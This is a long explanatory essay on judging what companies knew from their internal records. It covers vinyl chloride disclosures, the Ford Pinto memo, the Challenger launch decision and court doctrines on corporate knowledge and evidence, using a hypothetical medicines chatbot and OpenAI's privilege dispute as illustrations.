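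Another part of Wheeler's memo is better evidence of withholding. It lists material that the group had removed from the planned presentation or decided not to use. One item was a study of a small group of Dow workers, in which those exposed to vinyl chloride had about twice as many cancers as the comparison group. Another was a recommended exposure limit of 50 ppm. The group dropped it because the government tended to cut such limits tenfold, and no resin plant could have operated at 5 ppm.

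In July, according to Best, Duffield assured NIOSH that there was so far no reason to suspect a threat to human health. Rowe and Wheeler were in the room. Best recorded no mention of the Dow workers. With so few cancers, the difference could have been chance, but NIOSH never got the opportunity to judge that. The papers support a charge of selective disclosure because the companies revealed tumours in rats but left out the liver cancers and a worrying study of their own workers.

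### Subpoenas for the reviewers

The companies' lawyers also subpoenaed the book's publisher, the University of California Press, and its co-publisher, the Milbank Memorial Fund, for the reviewers' reports, drafts and emails. Five of the eight reviewers had to give depositions, sworn testimony taken before a trial. Lawyers for fifteen companies asked each of them whether they had checked the footnotes. Blanche Wiesen Cook, one of the five, told The Nation it was "harassment to silence independent research". Markowitz's deposition lasted five and a half days.

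Nathan Schachtman, a lawyer who defends companies in such cases, argues in *Succès de scandale* that the subpoenas arose because Markowitz was an expert witness in the litigation. He has a point, since lawyers are entitled to test the basis of an opposing expert's opinion, and the book was a large part of that basis. But asking Cook how long she had known Markowitz could not help establish what NIOSH heard in 1973.

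The Mississippi court moved the trial from February to September 2005. Most suits of this kind settle before a jury hears them, and a settlement leaves the historians' argument undecided.

Rosner, who died in May 2026, continued to testify in other cases. In *Burlington School District v. Monsanto Co* (U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont, 2026), a school district was suing over PCBs, toxic chemicals that Monsanto had made and that inspectors found in a high school. Monsanto asked the judge to exclude Rosner's testimony. The judge refused in March 2026, finding that a historian may testify about what the company knew and what it could have known. Both sides agreed that speculation about the company's state of mind was inadmissible. The judge deferred until trial any decision on whether particular claims in Rosner's 515-page report went too far, such as the claim that Monsanto was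 trying to "control the narrative".

Markowitz and Rosner had accepted much the same limit in their 2009 article. They wrote that a historian can establish that company representatives attended a string of meetings about lead poisoning, but not that someone "really knew" a statement was false. But a few pages earlier, they had described meetings at which chemical companies "discussed how to deceive the government". The vinyl chloride papers show what the companies decided to leave out, and sometimes why. "Deceive" is the historians' conclusion, and readers should be able to distinguish it from the companies' own words.

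### Paid readers on both sides

Companies began hiring historians long before this dispute. Rosner (2009), in *Trials and Tribulations*, cites a count of 57 historians who had worked for the tobacco industry. He also describes a recruiter's email seeking a historian to testify for companies in a lead paint case. The recruiter required the candidate to be a "good communicator" but not to know the subject.

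Louis Kyriakoudes, a historian who has testified for smokers, examined what the cigarette manufacturers' historians told juries about public awareness of the dangers of smoking. He reported in 2006 that they relied on sources such as newspapers and neglected the companies' own records. A jury could hear an accurate account of press coverage from such a witness without learning what the companies were doing to counter it.

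Scranton had also testified for asbestos companies. Asked whether a company should have warned its workers in the 1930s, he replied that "knowing" was ambiguous. He described "stages of knowing" in which scientists first identify a problem, then argue about its severity, then work out how to measure it and finally how to fix it. This is a reasonable description of how scientists reach agreement but a poor guide to when a company should warn people, because a worker can use a warning at the first stage, long before anyone has found a remedy.

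Schachtman has the opposite complaint, about historians who testify for injured workers. In *David Rosner RIP* (2026), a hostile obituary on his blog Tortini, he calls Rosner a partisan who merged radical politics with paid testimony. He also argues that lawyers can build a historical narrative from admissible documents without a historian's help. That argument is more persuasive for ten documents than for a very large collection.

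*Courting Clio* also argues that juries don't need a historian to tell them the obvious. It quotes Markowitz agreeing under oath that anyone in the 1930s would have to have been "quite a knucklehead" not to know that silica dust could cause the lung disease silicosis. But Rosner and Markowitz say they entered silicosis cases because companies had been arguing successfully that "no one" had heard of the disease.

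Schachtman's most useful objection is that ToxicDocs, an online database of industry papers that Rosner helped to create, generally lacks government and trade union records that might show those bodies neglecting safety too. The objection is serious for anyone using the database to compare companies with regulators. It matters less for checking a particular claim about a company, because ToxicDocs holds both Wheeler's memo, which hurts the companies, and Best's notes, which help them.

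Experts on both sides take fees, so a reader learns little from the fee alone. A more useful question is whether the expert saw everything produced in discovery or only what a lawyer picked out. Rosner and Markowitz say they refuse cases in which they cannot see all of it or cannot publish. The reader should also check whether the public can read the documents, then read a few of the most quoted ones in full, starting with any that supplied a title or headline. A trustworthy summary names the people who knew instead of "the industry" and includes the documents that weaken its argument. An account of the July 1973 meeting should therefore include both Duffield's answer about 250 ppm and the missing study of Dow's workers.

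## The Ford Pinto and the Challenger launch: from warning memo to decision

Ford's most famous internal record, usually called the Pinto memo, is a short table of costs and benefits that Ford's staff wrote to influence a regulator. Journalists copied it accurately but linked it to the wrong decision. Many people believe that Ford used it to decide against a safer fuel tank for the Pinto, a small car that could catch fire when another car hit it from behind, but the table concerned a different kind of accident.

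The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is the harder case, because an engineer's memo did warn of a disaster, and one of the managers who later voted to launch had received it and acted on it.

### The sum in the Pinto memo

*Pinto Madness* (1977), journalist Mark Dowie's investigation for Mother Jones, made the memo famous. Dowie wrote that Ford had waited eight years to improve the Pinto because an internal cost-benefit analysis "said it wasn't profitable to make the changes sooner". The magazine also printed the figures in *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage*, so anyone can redo the calculation.

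| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost** of changing cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

On these figures, the change would cost nearly three times what it was worth. It would break even only at a value of about $689,000 per life.

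The result depends heavily on the assumed number of injuries. Dowie objected that Ford had assumed one serious injury for each death, whereas a specialist at a Californian burn centre estimated ten. With 1,800 injuries instead of 180, the benefit rises to about $158 million and the change is worth making. Ford may therefore have been wrong by its own method, but that is a separate question from the memo's purpose.

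The memo's title, "Fatalities Associated with Crash-Induced Fuel Leakage and Fires", could easily fit the Pinto, but the table's heading refers more narrowly to the static rollover test in a federal safety standard. In that test, technicians slowly turn a car onto its side and roof and measure how much fuel leaks. The Pinto was notorious for its danger in rear-end collisions, which could drive the tank forward onto exposed bolts. Dowie wrote that the $11 change would have helped in both kinds of accident, but the heading mentions only rollovers. He also compared the $11 change with a $5.08 rubber bladder that would fit inside the tank, but the comparison is doubtful because he cited a rear-end crash test for the bladder.

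Ford wrote the memo for regulators, and J.C. Echold, its director of automotive safety, attached it to a letter to the US Department of Transportation. Dowie reported this a few paragraphs after writing that such memos "are not released to the public". Ford took its value for a life from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's road safety agency, which had estimated the loss to society from a death at $200,725 in a 1972 report. Ford rounded the figure down. The memo's table has no entry for lawsuits, though people often retell the story as a comparison between the cost of repairs and the cost of lawsuits.

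The 12.5 million vehicles were roughly a year's US sales by all manufacturers. Ford was making about half a million Pintos a year, or 4% of that number.

Dowie's chronology dates the memo to late 1972, while other accounts date it to 1973. The Pinto went into production in August 1970, so the memo's calculation, which used a 1972 estimate, cannot record the choice of the car's tank.

The memo proves that people at Ford were willing to tell a regulator that preventing 180 deaths a year was not worth $11 a vehicle. Ford may have reasoned the same way when it designed cars, including when it considered changing the Pinto after 1972, but the memo alone leaves that a guess. Showing that Ford made such a trade-off over the Pinto requires a record that its staff wrote for people who could change the car.

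### The report the jury saw

The jury in the best-known Pinto lawsuit never saw the memo, because the trial judge excluded it from evidence (Tamura, 1981). In May 1972, Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway and another car hit it from behind. Gray died of her burns, and the fire disfigured her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw. In 1978 the jury awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. Ford appealed, and the presiding judge, Tamura (1981), upheld the reduced award in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co*.

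The jurors did have a report called "Fuel System Integrity Program Financial Review", which Ford engineers presented at a product review meeting in April 1971. It dealt with a proposed federal standard for fuel leaks in crashes at up to 30 mph. The engineers had assumed that Ford would have to move the tank above the rear axle in all its cars from 1974. Seven crash tests had since suggested that this was "probably not required". Most cars might instead need a rubber "flak suit" to shield the tank, which would cost $4, or else two suits or a bladder, which would cost $8. The engineers recommended leaving room for these parts in the design but delaying them until 1976, which would save $10.9 million.

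This report is much closer to what Dowie thought he had found. The engineers wrote it for senior managers, it applied to the Pinto, and it recommended postponing a safety part to save money. However, it covered nearly every car Ford made, and the engineers thought a stronger rear structure might be enough by itself. Ford had also been making Pintos for eight months by then, so the report can't explain the original design. It is better evidence about Gray's car, which Ford built that October.

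Ford's Chassis Design Office wrote an earlier report in September 1970, just after production began. The office warned that the government's proposed limits for rear-end crashes would probably force Ford to move its fuel tanks to a more protected place, and that Ford had no plans to do so. It singled out the Pinto as the smallest car line "with most difficulty in achieving compliance". Both reports were about meeting a future rule, and neither contains a manager's opinion on whether the car was safe enough to sell in the meantime.

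### From crash tests to "conscious disregard"

To win punitive damages, Grimshaw had to prove malice, which in California could be conscious disregard of other people's safety, even without a wish to hurt anyone. This meant that the defendant was "aware of the probable dangerous consequences of his conduct" and deliberately failed to avoid them. Ford objected that the trial judge had told the jury to consider "possible" results, arguing that almost any design carries some possible risk and that a safer one nearly always exists. Tamura agreed that "probable" was more accurate, but thought the difference had not misled the jury.

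Tamura cited no minutes in which managers chose to sell a dangerous car. He put the finding together from several pieces of evidence:

- In crash tests at 21 mph, the Pinto's tank had punctured and leaked, while modified cars had passed similar tests.
- An engineer who later ran the testing programme admitted that the results had gone up the chain of command.
- Engineers signed off the car to their superiors, level by level, until it reached vice-presidents Robert Alexander and Harold MacDonald and finally Lee Iacocca, who had conceived the Pinto.
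- MacDonald chaired the meeting in April 1971 that discussed the Financial Review.
- Harley Copp, a former executive in charge of crash testing, testified that top managers had gone ahead to save money, knowing about both the danger and the cheap remedies.

Tamura held that a jury could reasonably conclude from this evidence that management had knowingly put drivers at risk. The court treated the two vice-presidents' conduct as Ford's because they were senior enough.

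There is good evidence that senior people received the test results, because Ford's own engineer confirmed it. The evidence of their motive is weaker and relies heavily on Copp, whom Ford had pushed into early retirement in 1976. Copp said this was because he spoke out about safety, while Ford blamed absences and poor work.

Copp later described himself as a major source for Dowie, according to *Polishing up the Pinto* (2005), a business ethics article. The article also reports that Dowie used material from the Center for Auto Safety, a campaign group that had received information from lawyers preparing cases against Ford. The magazine's account and the court evidence both depended on Copp and on documents that plaintiffs' lawyers had collected, so they confirm each other less than they appear to.

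### Why an appeal opinion tells one side

Many accounts of the Pinto take their facts from Tamura's opinion, which is risky because appeal judges do not retry a case. Ford argued that no reasonable jury could have found malice, so the court had to assume that the jury believed Grimshaw's witnesses wherever the evidence conflicted. Tamura warned readers at the start that he would be "resolving all conflicts" in the plaintiffs' favor.

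The two sides disagreed about the speed of the crash. In Tamura's account, the other car was travelling at 28 to 37 mph when it struck. Ford's basic position at the trial was that the car had been going faster than 50 mph, and Grimshaw's side accepted that even a state-of-the-art fuel system could fail at that speed. Gary Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, read the trial record and found an enormous amount of evidence for each side. Tamura mentioned Ford's argument only when discussing a dispute over jury instructions, and did not give Ford's figure.

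Tamura also described the Pinto's bumper as flimsier than that of any other American car. According to *Polishing up the Pinto*, a prosecution witness in a later criminal case against Ford conceded that the bumpers on three competing cars were about the same, adding, "I would say they were all bad."

The opinion is inconsistent about the Financial Review. It puts the saving from delay at $20.9 million, but the extract in its footnote gives $10.9 million. Alexander attended the April meeting according to one passage, but in another Tamura only infers that he was there because he usually came. Alexander's presence is part of the case that senior managers knew, so a historian would want the attendance list. The opinion is reliable evidence of what the jury was entitled to believe, but a historian would need the trial record to judge what probably happened.

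### Did anyone decide to sell an unsafe car?

Schwartz drew on that record in "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991) and concluded that Ford put the tank behind the axle mainly because of trunk space and American custom. A Ford engineer had similarly complained to Dowie that a tank over the axle would leave room for only one set of golf clubs. Schwartz set aside the bladder because experts at the trial had disagreed about whether it was feasible in the early 1970s, and the verdict did not show which experts the jury believed.

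That left a modest package of changes. Tamura's opinion lists a better bumper at $2.60, an axle housing without protruding bolts at $2.10, and reinforcing members along and across the rear at $2.40 and $1.80. The total is $8.90, in line with Schwartz's figure of $9. Schwartz thought it plausible that Ford had rejected the package because of its cost, knowing that this would increase the chance of deaths. This charge is narrower than Dowie's but still serious. Schwartz had to assume the motive because he did not find it written down.

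It is also uncertain how dangerous the Pinto would have looked to people at Ford. Dowie estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people who would otherwise have escaped serious injury, but NHTSA's investigators had counted 27 deaths in rear-end fires by 1978. The defect was probably real, but it was hard to see in the overall numbers. *Polishing up the Pinto* repeats figures from Schwartz showing 7.0 fatal accidents with fire per million Pintos each year, against 7.3 for small cars generally. For rear-end fires alone, a Ford analysis put the Pinto's fatality rate about a fifth above that of comparable cars.

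Dennis Gioia, who coordinated recalls at Ford in the mid-1970s, twice voted against recalling the Pinto. Texas Public Radio (2020) reports that he relied on the evidence he had at the time, and that more than forty years later he still wasn't sure he had been right. Gioia has an obvious interest in presenting those votes sympathetically. But the difficulty he describes is real, because he had to judge a small number of fires without knowing how famous the car would become.

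Drawing on original documents and interviews, Lee and Ermann (1999) argue in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative* that the Pinto was a routine product of separate units within Ford, which worked within a wider network of organisations and rules. They reject the search for a culprit and argue that Ford never made a "decision" to market an unsafe vehicle.

It is unclear whether anyone asked the people who approved the Pinto to weigh the risk of fire. An engineer who had worked on the car told Dowie that nobody had informed Iacocca about the tank, because "that person would have been fired." If so, Tamura was wrong to write that the officials who made the final decision all knew the test results.

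Lee and Ermann's explanation doesn't necessarily excuse Ford, because if Iacocca frightened engineers into silence, he was partly responsible for what he didn't know. That accusation differs from the one in the popular story, in which executives read a calculation and chose to let people burn.

### Five links between a memo and a decision

The Ford records suggest five things to check before using a memo as evidence about a decision:

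1. Receipt: did the memo, or an accurate summary of it, reach the person who decided?
2. Authority: could that person have changed or stopped the plan?
3. Timing: did it arrive before the decision, and early enough for someone to act?
4. Reply: what did the recipient write, say or do in response?
5. Alternatives: what other courses did people consider, and why did they reject them?

Timing is usually the quickest thing to check, and the Pinto memo came too late to explain the original tank. The Financial Review reached people with authority before Ford built Gray's car, and it listed alternatives with prices, but the record contains no reply. Tamura treated the recommendation to wait as a decision to wait, which is reasonable because Ford did not add the parts to Gray's car. The managers' reasons are still unknown. They may have cared only about the money, or believed their engineers' hope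 that further tests would make the parts unnecessary.

The lack of a record connecting a warning memo to a decision doesn't prove that a company is innocent. People often reply to a memo by phone or in a corridor, and later readers can learn what was said only from testimony. Challenger is a useful case because investigators began questioning witnesses within weeks of the accident.

### Boisjoly's memo and the waivers

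Challenger broke up 73 seconds after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each joint had two rubber seals (O-rings), and cold rubber is slow to spring back into a gap. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to investigate the accident.

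Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had written to Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, on 31 July 1985. On a flight that April, one joint's first O-ring had failed to seal and gas had eroded the second. Boisjoly warned that if this happened in a joint between the main segments of the booster, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". He feared that Thiokol would lose a flight unless it acted immediately.

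This warning is far clearer than anything in the Ford reports, and it is alarming even without hindsight. But Boisjoly asked only for a full-time team with the authority to fix the joint. He did not mention cold weather or ask Thiokol to stop the flights. The memo therefore shows that Lund knew the joint could kill a crew, but not that anyone knew in July that a launch on a freezing morning would be especially dangerous.

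Lund responded on 20 August by announcing a task force to work on the seals. The day before, Thiokol and Marshall had briefed NASA headquarters on the damage and advised that the shuttle could safely keep flying as long as the joints passed certain checks. The task force struggled to get help. On 1 October another engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a memo with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. The response suggests that managers believed there was a problem but thought they could repair it while the shuttle kept flying.

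NASA's files appeared more damning. In 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle, because engineers could no longer count on the second O-ring as a backup. The following year it waived its requirement for a backup. In July 1985 Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint, which formally required staff to resolve the seal problem before the next flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The Rogers commission found that two managers senior to him, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not know about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

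### The night before the launch

On the evening of 27 January, thirty-four engineers and managers in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a teleconference about the forecast of temperatures far below freezing at the Florida launch site. Thiokol's engineers faxed their charts, and Lund recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F. That was the rings' estimated temperature on the coldest previous launch, when a large amount of hot gas had got past the first seals. The next morning, the O-rings would be more than 20 degrees colder than that.

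Mulloy objected that gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, another Marshall manager, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. The most senior manager in the room, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then decided to recommend a launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it.

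The engineers had weakened their case by not charting seal damage against temperature for every flight. When the commission made this comparison, it found damage on all four flights with seal temperatures below 65°F but on only three of the twenty warmer flights. Including the undamaged flights revealed the pattern, because all of them had been warm. On the evidence presented that night, Mulloy's point about the launch at 75°F was fair.

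Mulloy and Hardy heard Thiokol's warning in detail, but Moore and Aldrich, who stood above Mulloy in the approval chain and had final authority, never learned that Thiokol had first advised against the launch. Whether NASA knew therefore depends on which officials are meant. Someone who found only the engineers' charts in a company's records might assume that its top executives had seen them.

### Vaughan's change of mind

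The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who had previously studied corporate crime, began her research on Challenger suspecting, as many people did, that managers under schedule pressure had calculated the risk and knowingly broken safety rules. Mulloy's waivers looked like the best evidence of this.

Vaughan changed her mind after reading far more of the archive than the published inquiry had quoted. The archive included more than 120,000 pages of NASA and Thiokol documents and transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she explained that waivers were part of NASA's rules. Engineers had to give a technical reason for accepting a known problem, and managers then reviewed and signed the waiver. People at NASA therefore saw waivers as a way of following the rules, although they looked like violations to outsiders.

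She called the larger process the normalisation of deviance, and found the same sequence repeated over several years. Engineers noticed a sign of danger, such as an eroded O-ring. They and their managers officially acknowledged it, reviewed the evidence, and officially accepted the risk. The shuttle then flew, and its safe return became evidence for accepting slightly worse damage the next time. Thiokol's engineers took part in this and repeatedly supported flying with the joint as it was. When they argued against a launch in January 1986, the people they were trying to persuade had years of approvals on file, some based on the engineers' own analysis.

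In Vaughan's account, Boisjoly's memo is still a serious warning, but a manager in 1985 would have seen it beside formal reviews concluding that the joint was an acceptable risk. Those reviews attracted far less attention after the disaster because they were routine. Her account gained support in 2003, when the board investigating the loss of the shuttle Columbia found that NASA had similarly grown used to foam striking the vehicle during launch.

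Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, argued in an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan had used culture to explain what was really an exercise of power. His best evidence is the teleconference, where the engineers opposed the launch and managers with authority over them reversed that recommendation. Boisjoly told the commission that the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Normally, a contractor had to show that a launch was safe. Vaughan answered this kind of objection by pointing out that Marshall's managers always questioned contractors aggressively, and that those on the call believed they were applying the usual standards to a weak technical argument.

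Her sources are also biased. NASA's staff wrote review papers to justify flying, so an archive full of them tends to make each step look well reasoned. Some steps were badly reasoned, and Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared them to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. People who accept a danger gradually and sincerely can still be at fault.

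Vaughan is more convincing about the years before the launch than about the last evening. Managers documented the waivers and gave reasons for them, which makes little sense if they were secretly planning to endanger astronauts. Perrow's explanation fits the final decision better, because the engineers had explicitly opposed this launch and Thiokol's managers reversed the company's recommendation in half an hour without any new test results.

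## How courts decide what a company knew

When the defendant is a company, a court has to reach a verdict on the company itself. It cannot stop at finding that some employees knew something and others did not, as a historian can when describing which NASA officials knew of the engineers' objections to launching Challenger. American courts normally treat whatever employees learn in their jobs as known to the employer, so if one employee knew everything that matters, the company did too. Judges disagree about whether a company knew something when several employees each knew a part and nobody put the parts together.

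### The sum of what employees knew

Thirty-one times between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer named James McDonough handed a teller at the Bank of New England several checks at once. Each check was for less than $10,000, but he always left with a single bundle of cash worth more than that. Banks had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 to the government within fifteen days. The bank reported none of McDonough's withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena, and a jury convicted it of thirty-one wilful violations. A federal appeals court upheld the convictions in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987).

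The trial judge had told the jurors that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". If employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B a second part and C a third, the bank knew all of it. The bank objected that a jury could then convict it merely for poor internal communication. Bownes answered that large companies divide information when they divide work, and that without such an instruction they could claim innocence because no single employee had understood the whole rule.

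To convict the bank, prosecutors had to prove more than what its employees collectively knew. They also had to prove that the bank acted wilfully, either because an employee deliberately failed to file a report or because the bank showed "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty.

The leading case for collective knowledge may not have needed the theory. The judge's employees A, B and C were hypothetical, and the evidence indicated that some actual employees knew nearly everything. The branch's two head tellers, Patricia Murphy and Carol Orlandella, knew how McDonough withdrew the money and knew about the duty to report. A May 1983 memo had told head tellers to report multiple transactions that totaled more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed this with both women. A former teller testified that Murphy once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer".

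Some of the other evidence was weaker. Bownes quoted an internal memo concluding that whoever managed the branch "would have to have known that something strange was going on". The memo was written after an investigation of the withdrawals, so it is a judgment in hindsight, not a record of what the manager thought at the time. The jury also heard that officers told the branch on 7 August 1984 that the withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report the 31 July withdrawal but did not. That is good evidence of indifference in August, but weaker evidence of what the tellers understood a year earlier.

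The jury acquitted both head tellers of helping the bank break the law. Those acquittals can be consistent with the bank's conviction, because jurors could have doubted that either woman acted wilfully and still found the bank flagrantly indifferent.

### Limits on adding knowledge together

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling slightly radioactive material. It certified that it had no conflicts of interest, but it was also working for companies involved in that recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which punishes people who knowingly submit false claims for public money. The trial judge told the jurors to combine the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information", and they found that SAIC had knowingly submitted sixty false claims.

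Writing for the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that had doubted collective intent in the tobacco case a year earlier, Tatel (2010) threw out the fraud verdict in *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (SAIC). Congress had defined "knowingly" as actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. The jury instruction let jurors find against SAIC even if nobody knew about both its contract with the commission and the other clients, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Tatel thought this would punish a failure of communication as if it were fraud.

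Tatel also answered Bownes's worry that companies would hide behind their own structure. A company that organises itself so that nobody learns the awkward facts may be guilty of deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, so the government can prove its case without pooling employees' knowledge. This approach is better for judging an AI company because it distinguishes honest confusion from a manager's instruction to testers not to send results to senior management.

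Tatel did not clear SAIC, because some employees apparently knew about both the promise and the conflicting work, and jurors could have relied on those employees' knowledge alone. When the case returned to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, both sides asked for rulings without a trial. The judge refused in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* because the facts about SAIC's knowledge were still in dispute.

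Securities cases, in which investors say that a company's statements misled them, often ask what a particular speaker knew. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), the Fifth Circuit considered what was known by the officials who made or approved the statement or supplied information for it, rather than the combined knowledge of all employees. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), the Seventh Circuit said that investors can sometimes show that a company knew its statement was false without naming a guilty executive. Judge Richard Posner gave the example of General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He reasoned that somebody senior enough to know the truth must have approved such an announcement.

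These approaches lead to different results for Larkspur, the invented medicines chatbot. The tester knew that nine answers were wrong, and the press officer announced that testing had found no errors. Under the Bank of New England instruction, the company would count as knowing that its announcement was false even if nobody knew both facts. Tatel's approach would require proof that the company had avoided learning the truth or recklessly ignored it. The Fifth Circuit would examine the knowledge of the press officer and of anyone who approved the wording or supplied information for it. Posner's shortcut probably would not help, since a senior manager could easily be unaware of nine bad answers in 400.

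A court also has to be sure that the internal record contradicts the public statement. Elon Musk's companies X and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI in 2025 over the decision to build ChatGPT into the iPhone. They argued that Apple had praised the safety of OpenAI's products while limiting its own employees' use of them. In *X Corp. and X.AI LLC v. Apple Inc., et al* (2026), Hal Ray, a magistrate judge in the US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, wrote that "this argument does not follow". Apple might have wanted safeguards for every AI tool, or might have thought OpenAI's tools were the safest and still wanted a policy. Ray's logic is sound, but he made Apple hand over only the policies and not all the documents about them, which might have shown Apple's actual reason for the limits.

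### Getting one email before a jury

Suppose that a child falls ill after a parent follows a dose from Larkspur, and the family sues its maker in a federal court. Their lawyers want to use the team lead's warning to the head of product. Here is the whole email:

> You should know before Thursday that Larkspur overstates about 2% of children's doses. Seven of the nine errors we found were rounding errors of under 5%. The other two doubled the dose. Support says a pharmacist in the pilot complained about the same thing in March.

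The family must first authenticate the email, which means showing that it is what they claim it is. This doesn't establish that the email is right about the doses. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that the team lead sent it. The address, the date and the mention of Thursday will usually be enough if the company produced the email in discovery. Since 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify a digital copy in writing, for instance by matching its hash, a digital fingerprint. Someone holding a leaked screenshot would probably need a witness, or details that only an insider could have known.

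The next obstacle is hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay, so it matters what the family wants the email to prove. If they only want to show that the company warned its head of product, the email isn't hearsay, because it shows this whether or not the warning was correct. If they want to prove that Larkspur overstated doses, they need Rule 801(d)(2), which lets them use an employee's statement against the employer if it concerned the employee's job and was made while the employee still worked there. Testing is the team lead's job, so the email qualifies. The same email from a receptionist, or from the team lead a week after resigning, probably would not.

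Rule 801(d)(2) doesn't require the employee to have seen the problem firsthand, so jurors could see a confident email from a team lead who had only heard about the test. Historians ask what an author could have seen before they rely on a document, but a court may admit the document and leave that question to the jurors. Individual defendants' private writing can also be used against them, as OpenAI president Greg Brockman's journal was in *Musk v. Altman*.

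The pharmacist in the last sentence did not work for the company, so the complaint is a second layer of hearsay inside the email. The family can use it to show that the company had heard a complaint. They would need the pharmacist's testimony or a separate hearsay exception to prove that the complaint was accurate.

The company cannot use Rule 801(d)(2) to introduce its own employees' reassuring emails, because the rule works only against the party whose employee made the statement. It may try the business records exception, Rule 803(6), which covers records that staff make routinely, at or near the time of the event, using information from someone who knew about it. The tester's log of 400 answers would probably qualify, but a one-off email about the log probably would not, whichever side offered it.

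Judges are wary of records that a company makes with a lawsuit in mind. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court refused to let a railway use a statement its train driver had given after a crash, because such statements were mainly useful for litigation rather than for running the railway. A memo defending Larkspur's doses, written after the child fell ill, would meet the same objection. These rules make it easier to show a jury employees' alarm than their reassurance, so trial exhibits may give a gloomier picture than the company's files did.

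The completeness rule, Rule 106, protects the company against selective quotation. If the family's lawyer reads out only the first sentence, the company can insist that the jury hear about the rounding errors at the same time. The family's lawyer will then bring up the two doubled doses. Before December 2023, courts disagreed about whether a party could complete a quotation with words that were themselves hearsay. The amended rule allows this and also covers unrecorded spoken statements.

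If the head of product had phoned the team lead and said "We'll put a warning on the page", the company could ask to present that reply, but it would have to explain why the email was misleading on its own. The rule would not let the company add ten unrelated emails in which managers expressed support for safety.

### OpenAI's deleted books

The family could face a further difficulty if the team lead had also sent the warning to the company's lawyer, because the company might then claim privilege. Copying in a lawyer doesn't make an email privileged, since the privilege covers only confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that it doesn't cover the underlying facts either, so the company would still have to answer questions about whether Larkspur had doubled any doses.

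OpenAI has fought over privilege in a copyright case brought by authors. According to *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Stein, 2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded pirated books from the website Library Genesis in 2018. OpenAI made two datasets from the books, used them to train GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024 its lawyers told the authors that it had deleted them "due to their non-use".

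The authors asked for more detail about the reasons. OpenAI replied that the reasons were privileged, and in June 2025 it tried to replace its earlier letters with versions that left out "non-use". The next month its lawyers wrote that they did not believe there were any non-privileged reasons.

Magistrate judge Ona Wang ruled against OpenAI twice. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025), she first found that most of the Slack messages and emails then in dispute were not legal advice. In November 2025 she ordered OpenAI to hand over lawyers' messages about the data deletion, ruling that it had waived its privilege. In her view, OpenAI had disclosed one of its supposedly privileged reasons for the deletion and then kept changing its position. She also thought that by denying wilful infringement it had claimed good faith, and so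 could not withhold evidence of what it believed.

Judge Sidney Stein set aside the waiver order on 6 February 2026. He held that the phrase "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, so OpenAI had not disclosed anything privileged. He also held that denying wilfulness is different from claiming good faith, because the authors have to prove wilfulness. OpenAI had promised not to present a good-faith defence. It can still argue that its copying was fair use, but it would risk losing the privilege if employees testified that they had believed the copying was lawful. Their state of mind greatly affects the damages, which can reach $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, while a successful good-faith defence can reduce them to $200.

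The authors also relied on the crime-fraud exception, which Minnesota had used against the tobacco companies. Wang privately read a sample of the messages and rejected that argument, and Stein agreed with her.

American courts generally don't let jurors treat a valid claim of privilege as a sign of guilt, since companies might then avoid asking for legal advice. Historians can draw that inference but usually shouldn't, because careful companies also consult lawyers before deleting pirated books, just as guilty ones do.

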